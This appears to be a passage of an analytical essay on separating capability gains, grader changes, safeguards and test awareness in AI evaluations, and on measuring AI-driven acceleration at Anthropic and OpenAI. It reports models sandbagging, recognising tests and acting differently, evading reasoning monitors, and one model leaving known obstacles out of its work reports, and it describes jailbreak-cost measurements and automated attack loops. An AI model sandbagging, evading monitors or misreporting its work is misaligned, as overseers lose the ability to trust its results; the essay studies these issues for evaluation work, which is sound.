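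In capability tests, testers often change the harness on purpose. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of development tasks and picks one that suits the model before it runs the main test. A new model's result therefore partly reflects what testers have learned about scaffolds in the past year. Running last year's model in this year's best scaffold shows how much that knowledge raises the score.

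### Changes in the grader

To separate a new grader from a new model, testers have both graders score both years' stored responses. Suppose the violation rates are these:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Last year's responses** | 12% | 9% |
| **This year's responses** | 15% | 10% |

Both graders find more violations in this year's responses than in last year's, but the published rate falls from 12% to 10% because the grader also changed. The Shapley values are +2 percentage points for the change in model and −4 for the change in grader. A developer looking only at the published rate might mistakenly announce an improvement.

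The graders disagree about the size of the rise, and only human labels can show which is closer. Testers need a labelled sample from each year, because a grader can make different mistakes on different systems. From each sample they estimate the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging Chouldechova and colleagues' formula then gives the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

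The correction returns the true rate of 50% for both systems in the example. It works badly when a grader is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the sample become large errors in the result.

Rules about cheating are part of the grading too. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in a task. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. If these checks improve over a year, a new model loses successes that an older model would have kept, so measured progress is too low. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such a rule can affect the result. Testers should also run the current checks on the earlier year's archived transcripts before they compare the two years.

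Regrading a transcript may not be enough when the grader inspects files or a running program that the model left behind, so testers need to store those as well. Regrading also fails if the grader influenced the run. In some automated attacks, a program keeps rewriting a prompt until the grader accepts a response as harmful, then stops. A stricter grader would have rejected that response and let the attack continue, perhaps producing a more harmful response. The archive doesn't contain those further attempts, so testers have to repeat the attack with the new grader.

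## Separating capability gains from mitigations

Bridging runs can show how much of a change came from the test. The rest came from the system, and testers have to divide it between the model and its safeguards. In the invented case, $C$ (the share of harmful tasks that the model can complete) and $B$ (the share of attempts that get past the safeguards) were both known. To measure them separately, testers usually need unreleased versions of the system.

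### Running one model with its safeguards off and on

The direct method is to run the same tasks repeatedly while adding one layer of protection at a time. It starts from a *helpful-only* model, a version that the developer trained without refusals. The results might look like this:

| Version of the system | Who is asking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without refusals, no filters | ordinary testers | 60% |
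| Released model, no filters | ordinary testers | 35% |
| Released model with filters | ordinary testers | 4% |
| Released model with filters | skilled attackers | 12% |

Refusal training lowers the rate from 60% to 35%, and the filters lower it further to 4%, but skilled attackers bring it back up to 12%. For this same system, one developer could publish the 60% measured without mitigations and another the 4% measured with them.

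The helpful-only version was trained differently, so it may differ from the released model in skill as well as in willingness to answer. Testers can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If both score the same on those tasks, the 25-point gap between them is probably due to refusals.

Outsiders rarely have access to a helpful-only model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, worked around this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They measured capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions that cover potentially dangerous chemistry but are harmless enough not to trigger filters. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

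| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Testing knowledge alone would have put GPT-4o and o1 in the same class, while testing compliance alone would have grouped o1 with two models that know much less. Bowen and colleagues therefore argue that companies should publish results from before and after mitigation. If a model is safe because it knows little, its successor may know a lot, and the public then depends on untested safeguards. A model that is safe because it refuses becomes dangerous if someone steals its weights or gets around the refusals. Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to have access to models without mitigations. At a minimum, they ask companies to disclose whether a model exceeds a capability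 threshold set in advance.

In a mid-2025 survey, only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results both with and without mitigations. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without clearly defining the term, Google reported only results with mitigations for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

More recent system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, treat capability and safeguards separately. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated the models' capability as High in cybersecurity and biology, then described the safeguards it had built for that level. But a rating shows only which side of a threshold a model is on. Two models rated High could differ threefold in how many tasks they complete, so a reader can't use ratings to work out how much capability and safeguards each contributed to a change in results. OpenAI probably has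 the underlying results, since its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating both models and safeguards at every stage of development.

### Why multiplying the two rates isn't enough

Even a reader who has both rates can't calculate measured risk from them. Take 100 tasks, of which the model can do 60, and safeguards that fail on 20. Multiplying gives 12 completed tasks. But if all 20 failures are on tasks the model can do, attackers complete 20. If all 20 are among the 40 tasks it can't do, they complete none. In general,

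$$\max(0,\;C+B-1)\;\le\; R\;\le\;\min(C,B).$$

The result could plausibly be lower or higher than 12. A filter that detects detailed, accurate instructions will block competent answers and let confused ones through, which moves the result towards 0. If a developer has strong safeguards for biology but neglects other subjects, it may leave gaps where its model is strong, and the result would move towards 20.

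If $\rho$ is the correlation across tasks between the model being able to do a task and the safeguards failing on it, then

$$R = CB+\rho\sqrt{C(1-C)\,B(1-B)}.$$

Here the square root is 0.196, so a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the result from 12% to 16%, and a correlation of −0.2 lowers it to 8%.

The problem is worse for a year-on-year change. Last year's rates of 20% and 50% also allow any result from 0% to 20%, so the change could be anything from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 20. If the correlation went from 0 to 0.2 during the year, measured risk rose by 6 points instead of 2. The other 4 points came from a change in *which* tasks the safeguards miss, and that change can't be detected from $C$ and $B$ alone.

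The solution is to measure the joint result. Testers can run every task with the safeguards off, keep the ones the model completes, and count how many of those still succeed with the safeguards on. If $B$ is the share that still succeed, $C \times B$ is exact, provided that the model completes no task with the safeguards on that it fails with them off. The testers have to grade whether each answer completes the task, because a model can comply and still give a useless answer. In FAR.AI's example, 70% accuracy and 50% compliance mean that GPT-4o could have both known the answer and complied on 20% to 50% of the requests. Since both rates came from the same questions, a question-by-question count would narrow this range.

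### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested, so it also records how long its experts take to find one. That time rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two leading systems of 2024 and 2025.

To turn effort into a value of $B$, an analyst has to choose a time limit. With a one-hour limit, the safeguards would appear to have gone from useless to fully effective, because AISI's experts would have beaten the earlier system and failed against the later one. They would have beaten both within ten hours, so that limit would show no improvement. The appropriate limit depends on which attackers are the concern, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Reporting the share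 of attacks that succeed within each of several limits is better than picking one.

The 40-fold figure covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. It also compares just two systems, and the 10 minutes was the time taken to find and apply a publicly known attack. Part of the increase may therefore show only that the later system resisted that particular attack. AISI found much less progress in other areas. Basic attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break outside biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are especially hard to protect because users can switch off external safeguards and easily remove the refusal training.

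Testers cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that scores on a science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributed the differences mainly to how much work developers had put into their defences.

The 40-fold figure lost some of these qualifications as it spread. A UK government press release called it an improvement "between model generations", which suggests a general rate of progress, although the release also said that protection still varies between companies. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is more careful, noting that the progress is not universal. AISI plans regular editions of the report, but in October 2026 its home page still linked to the first one.

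The choice of system can greatly affect how strong safeguards appear. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200, at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5. An evaluator who tested one company's model last year and another's this year could therefore mistake a large difference between companies for a change in safeguards over time.

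FAR.AI built its 1,500 attacks per model from publicly documented techniques. This makes the comparison fair, but a yearly series based on the same attacks would probably make progress look greater than it is, because developers can fix published weaknesses without making their models much more robust to new attacks. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some attacks private and giving experts time to invent others.

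### Refusals that look like inability

If testers measure capability on a model that refuses, they count some refusals as failures, which makes both the capability gain and the effect of the mitigations look too small. Suppose they use the released model without filters, shown in the table above, and record $C$ as 35% instead of 60%. If last year's model refused nothing, its 20% is still correct. The Shapley values become +6 points for capability and −4 for mitigations, instead of +14 and −12. Both pairs sum to the correct total of +2, so checking the total won't reveal the error.

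The best check is to test the helpful-only version of the model. If there isn't one, testers can read the failed responses and separate refusals from genuine attempts, although a deliberately vague answer is hard to classify.

A model could also sandbag. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to, but had found no model doing it unprompted by the time of its report. AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic takes the possibility seriously in its 2026 risk report. Testers can compare a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need the same skills. If a new model improves on the harmless tasks but gets worse on the dangerous ones, it is either refusing or sandbagging, unless the dangerous tasks are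 difficult in some way the harmless ones aren't.

### A capability test at its ceiling

When a model completes nearly every task in a suite, the suite can't register further gains. Any fall in measured risk then goes to the mitigations, and capability seems to have stopped mattering. In this example, the safeguards let through 50% of attempts in the old year and 20% in the new one, on both suites:

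| | Standard suite | Harder suite |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95% → 100% | 10% → 60% |
| Measured risk | 47.5% → 20% | 5% → 12% |
| Contribution of capability | +1.75 points | +17.5 points |
| Contribution of mitigations | −29.25 points | −10.5 points |

The standard suite's results are correct for the standard tasks, but they don't show that the system as a whole has become safer. It has become more dangerous on the tasks that last year's model mostly couldn't do.

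By 2026, the best models were scoring at or near the maximum on some cyber evaluations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Next Web (2026). ExploitBench therefore cannot measure any improvement in Astra's successors.

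Testers should look at capability scores before interpreting any fall in risk, and move to harder tasks when most scores are near 100%. AISI also uses simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models, but the test leaves room for later models to improve. Testers can also lower the cap on text or measure the cost of each success, as long as they apply the same rule to both years' models.

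### Models that recognise the test

If models behave better in tests they recognise, a developer may credit alignment training with an improvement that users never see. Suppose two successive models both break a rule in 10% of the runs they take for real work and 2% of the runs they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 30% of the test runs and the newer one recognises 80%, the measured rate of rule-breaking falls from 7.6% to 3.6%, even though nothing has changed for users.

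Models are likely to get better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. Models were already good at this in 2025. In a study by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model working as an agent.

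A test can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

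A model's guess about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed correctly, and in 22.8% of runs where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker. If the guess caused that difference, moving a tenth of all runs from the wrong guess to the right one would raise the score by almost 4 points without making the model more likely to respect warnings. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample, so the exact gaps may not hold for other tests. But the study is good evidence that testers can't assume which way awareness biases a result.

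Testers should therefore report how often each year's model recognises the test, next to its violation rate. A useful first check is to compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. However, the runs where it does may come from the least realistic scenarios, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing test runs with records of real use avoids both problems. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a test can still rank two models correctly even when recognising the test distorts both scores.

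### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Greater capability can raise a model's score on some safety tests. To answer one question in BBQ, a test of social bias, a model has to keep track of who did what when a grandfather and grandson tried to book a taxi. A more capable model will do better on such questions even if it is no less prejudiced. Its higher score then looks like a gain in safety and is usually attributed to the mitigations.

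Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this systematically across many benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models, which served as a single capability score. It captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and a similar score captured 78.3% among 27 base models, which haven't been trained to chat. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the scores on each safety benchmark.

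Two common measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, largely measured capability. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at only 67.5% on average. The models tested are now old, and they ranged from very small ones to the largest open models of the time, so correlations are probably weaker among models of similar strength.

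*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzes results at the level of individual questions. It uses a form of item response theory in which success on a question can depend on several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The method found two main abilities without any information about what each benchmark was for, and Ai2 identified them as general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety.

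Tests of harmful requests did much better. HarmBench had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with safety and only 0.32 with reasoning. Squaring 0.32 gives about 0.10, close to AISI's figure for how much capability explains robustness to attack. So the problem seems serious for tests of bias and preference and fairly small for tests of jailbreaks, at least among the models in Ai2's data, all of which came out by March 2025.

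For WMDP, the error goes in the opposite direction. The version Ai2 used counts a model's refusal or failure to supply dangerous knowledge as a success, so scores fell as reasoning improved, with a correlation of −0.89. A developer whose model became more knowledgeable would seem to have weakened its safeguards.

To separate capability gains from mitigations, testers can estimate how a safety score changes with capability across many models, then check whether a new model scores higher than that trend predicts. Suppose a bias score, where higher is better, rises by 4 points for each standard deviation of capability. A new model that is 1.5 standard deviations more capable than its predecessor should score 6 points higher. If it scores 7 points higher, better mitigations can explain only 1 point of the gain. This check can underestimate mitigations, because companies that build the most capable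 models may also spend the most on safety. The trend would then include some of the effect of that safety work, and testers would wrongly attribute it to capability.

### GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose main findings are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *thezvi*, shows several of these problems at once. On most alignment evaluations, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jailbreak resistance got worse in some respects, and OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

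The effects of the model and the mitigation are easiest to separate in the jailbreak result, because the order of events is known. Resistance fell with the new model, and OpenAI then changed the boundaries, which Mowshowitz says made up for part of the loss. To calculate the size of each effect, a reader needs the success rate of the same attacks on GPT-6 Astra, on GPT-6.2 Astra before the adjustment, and on GPT-6.2 Astra after it. The reader also needs the rate at which each version refuses harmless requests, since a developer can increase resistance by making a model refuse more of everything.

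The similar alignment scores are much harder to interpret, because awareness rose at the same time. Mowshowitz reads them as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, so the scores are compatible with better, worse or unchanged behaviour in real use.

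Evidence from realistic work would help more. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tasks would give a third data point. But the number of flags also depends on how well the monitor works, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Like a grader, a monitor can miss more of one model's violations than another's. OpenAI could measure this difference by planting known violations in each model's transcripts and counting how many the monitor finds.

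It is also unclear how much the model's capabilities changed. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level of biological risk. Outside evaluators had different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. That would explain the pattern, but so would differences between the evaluators' tests. Running a helpful-only version on the same tasks would rule out refusals, and harmless biology tasks of similar difficulty would help to detect sandbagging. In cybersecurity, the published rating can't show a gain because GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale.

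OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and limited who can use the more permissive versions of the model. These measures could lower real risk considerably without changing any test score, because an evaluator with approved access doesn't face the limits that would stop an attacker from getting an account.

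## Attributing a change when the factors cannot be rerun

Every method so far needs runs in which one factor changes while the others stay the same, which isn't possible for some causes. For example, a company's models might improve faster one year because its researchers had better AI assistants, but testing this directly would mean repeating the year without the assistants. Evaluators still need to estimate the assistants' effect, because they use the speed of progress to predict next year's results, and progress that AI is speeding up may keep accelerating.

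Even a small version of the experiment is hard to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. That August it began a second experiment with newer tools and more developers, but it later judged the data unreliable because more developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI (METR, 2026). If they were the ones AI helps most, the measured speed-up was too low.

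Analysts can instead compare the year with an earlier period, rule out rival causes and check whether several weak measures agree. They should first write down which alternative history they mean. "Without AI" could mean that researchers had no assistants at all, or that they kept the assistants of a year ago. AI's effect is larger when measured against the first. It is smaller if the company would otherwise have spent the money for AI on more researchers.

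### Comparing two periods at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

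The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range makes sense because the confidence interval doesn't cover doubts about the index itself.

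A ratio of two growth rates depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. Suppose an index rose by 19 points in the last year and by 10 points per year before that, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rate was unusually low and the normal rate was 12 points, the ratio falls to about 1.6. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

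Moving the start of the earlier period can also introduce other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. An analyst whose earlier period ended before late 2024 could mistake the effect of reasoning models for the effect of AI assistants. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis choices, so anyone quoting 1.9 should also give the comparison period.

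The choice of models also affected the estimate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with the rate otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

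An analyst measuring how fast the company is progressing should include unreleased models, but has to date every model the same way. If the analyst dates released models from their release and unreleased ones from the end of training, and release usually comes three months after training, the last year of the series will contain 15 months of progress. That would make the recent rate look 25% too high.

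When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An outsider can partly check this with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The other developers can't serve as a control group, though, because they also use AI assistants.

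The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, by different reasoning. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. In the example above, if 5 of the last year's 19 points were a one-off gain, the continuing rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier 10. This correction is reasonable, but it has to apply to both periods. If 2 of the earlier 10 points a year also came from unusually large runs, the ratio is 14 to 8, or 1.75.

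The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is true as far as anyone outside can tell, but unlike Ord's objection, his reply relies on evidence that isn't public.

### Ruling out causes and combining weak measures

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute than before, but if compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it contributed about equally to both rates and can't explain the difference between them. Ord's point still holds, because compute can grow steadily on average while increasing in large steps.

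According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate METR called uncertain.

An argument by elimination depends on its list of causes. Several modest improvements that each look too small could together explain much of the remaining change. The analyst also has to define the boundaries between causes. If researchers run thousands of AI agents, the computing power those agents use could count as either AI assistance or compute, and the choice would change the 80%.

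The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Rodriguez counts this timing as evidence that AI was the cause, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, the match in dates may be partly a coincidence, and what happened in 2026 is better evidence of AI's role.

Several measures of productivity also rose. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

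Staff estimates are higher still. In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March, the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. By October, informal Slack polls averaged about 12 times for the best internal model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because an individual's gain in output can differ from the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

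A little arithmetic shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could fit a twofold gain for the company. If AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor $u$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/u}.$$

With $u=12$, the factor is about 1.8 if AI helps with half of the work and 3.75 if it helps with four fifths. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling, but they would also be consistent with many other values.

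Combining weak measures helps most when their errors have different causes. Enthusiasm for AI could inflate both poll results and the amount of code people merge, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, don't depend on anyone's opinion. METR had such data, but the public can't check how heavily METR relied on it.

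A company could get better evidence by giving each new model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest. The other teams would keep using the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI. Comparing the two halves would show what the new model adds to the previous one, though probably not all of it, because the later half would benefit from results the earlier half shared.

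### What 80% of an acceleration means

The 80% is a share, and its meaning depends on the scale. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, its part of the acceleration is

$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)=1.72.$$

If it caused 80% of the logarithm, its part is

$$1.9^{0.8}\approx 1.67.$$

The two differ more when the acceleration is larger:

| Total acceleration | AI's part, if 80% of the extra speed | AI's part, if 80% of the logarithm |
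|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

On the first scale, the answer also depends on which alternative history is considered. If AI's part alone had happened, the rate would have been 1.72 times the earlier one. If everything except AI's part had happened, the rate would have been 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI made this year's progress $1.9/1.18\approx 1.61$ times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On the logarithmic scale, the answer is 1.67 in both cases.

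It isn't clear which METR meant. Bot Mutiny, CNA and Infobae all describe the 80% as a share of the acceleration and mention no scale, which fits a share of the extra 0.9 slightly better. At 1.9, the choice matters less than how rough the guess is, because a share of 60% instead of 80% would lower AI's part from 1.72 to 1.54.

### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic the right to remove non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included most of the reasoning behind the 80%, as well as the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

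Outsiders can therefore check how fast the released models improved, but they can't test the unreleased models that moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. They also can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR admits that its staff still disagreed after seeing the data and that the public has to rely on their judgement more than is ideal, as reported in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening sections.

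Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster. The second reason deserves some weight because it concerns the same risk that METR was studying. But it applies much less to a summary of how each METR researcher would divide the acceleration among its causes than to the methods Anthropic uses. Publishing a table of those estimates would show how much the researchers disagreed without revealing how to train a model.

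### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, or roughly two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring activity inside its own AI development.

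In its August risk report, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, although Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate of this speedup just below a factor of two, and Anthropic wrote that exceeding two overall was plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

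Anthropic changed its position within days in November, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) describes the 2 November version, in which Anthropic judged that no existing model had crossed the threshold but that this might happen soon. Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed past accelerations late. METR's report came out three days later, and Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. By 10 November, Anthropic was treating the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. That decision was based partly on what Anthropic expected from its next models, so it doesn't settle whether the August statement was wrong.

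METR's published figures don't settle it either. The threshold of 2 applies only to the acceleration that AI caused, so it can't be compared directly with the total of 1.9. With a share of 80%, AI's part is about 1.7. For that part to reach 2, the total would have to be 2.25 if the share refers to the extra speed, or 2.38 if it refers to the logarithm. Both totals are well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

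METR also compared this year with a period in which Anthropic's researchers already had AI assistants, while the August report compared the current pace with the pace without AI. Suppose those earlier assistants had made research 20% faster. On the logarithmic scale, today's pace would then be $1.67\times 1.2\approx 2.0$ times the pace without AI, which is right at the threshold. It is doubtful that the assistants helped that much, since AI slowed developers down in METR's experiment of early 2025. Still, the same evidence can put Anthropic on either side of the threshold, depending on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody has measured.

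The word "sustained" also matters if Ord is right that some of the gain was a single jump. More data will help, but a training delay will complicate the next comparison. In a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic's scores grow more slowly in early 2027, the delay could be the reason, even if its AI assistants are helping more than ever.

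### OpenAI's research tasks and a changing mix

In OpenAI's figures for November 2026, its AI systems' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to delegate, and they may have delegated more of the tasks the systems could do as they learned what the systems were good at. This could explain some of the rise.

Suppose the tasks are either routine or open-ended. Both of these invented histories give the reported figures:

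| | Routine share of tasks | Success on routine tasks | Success on open-ended tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| Later, if only delegation changed | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| Later, if staff delegated harder work | 10% | 91% | 41% | 46% |

In the first history, the AI didn't improve. In the second, it improved by 31 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate rose by less because staff trusted it with harder work. Kitagawa's formula would divide the rise in the second history into +31 points for the better AI and −8 for the harder mix, but it can't be applied using the overall rates alone.

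The length band partly solves the problem by stopping staff from switching to ten-minute tasks. But two tasks that each take three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. People's estimates of how long a task takes may also change once they are used to having AI do it.

Two bridging runs would separate the explanations best. In one, the current system would attempt a random sample of the earlier tasks, and in the other, the earlier system would attempt current tasks. OpenAI could also record each task's type, expected length and difficulty before anyone knows the result, along with the tasks that staff considered delegating but kept for themselves. If those records show that staff now delegate a larger share of open-ended work, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. The graders would also need a rule for tasks where a person helped.

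A doubled success rate also doesn't mean research goes twice as fast. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it to an AI takes half an hour of explaining and checking. If the AI fails, the researcher does the whole task. The expected time is 2.81 hours with a success rate of 23% and 2.12 hours with 46%, so delegation went from saving 6% of the researcher's time to saving 29%. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half instead, delegation would waste time in both periods.

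### Benchmarks and real work

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that benchmarks overstate how much AI has improved at real work. Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks up to then as flat. The November figures came out after his essay, and they count against his view only to the extent that they reflect improvement in the AI rather than a change in the choice of tasks.

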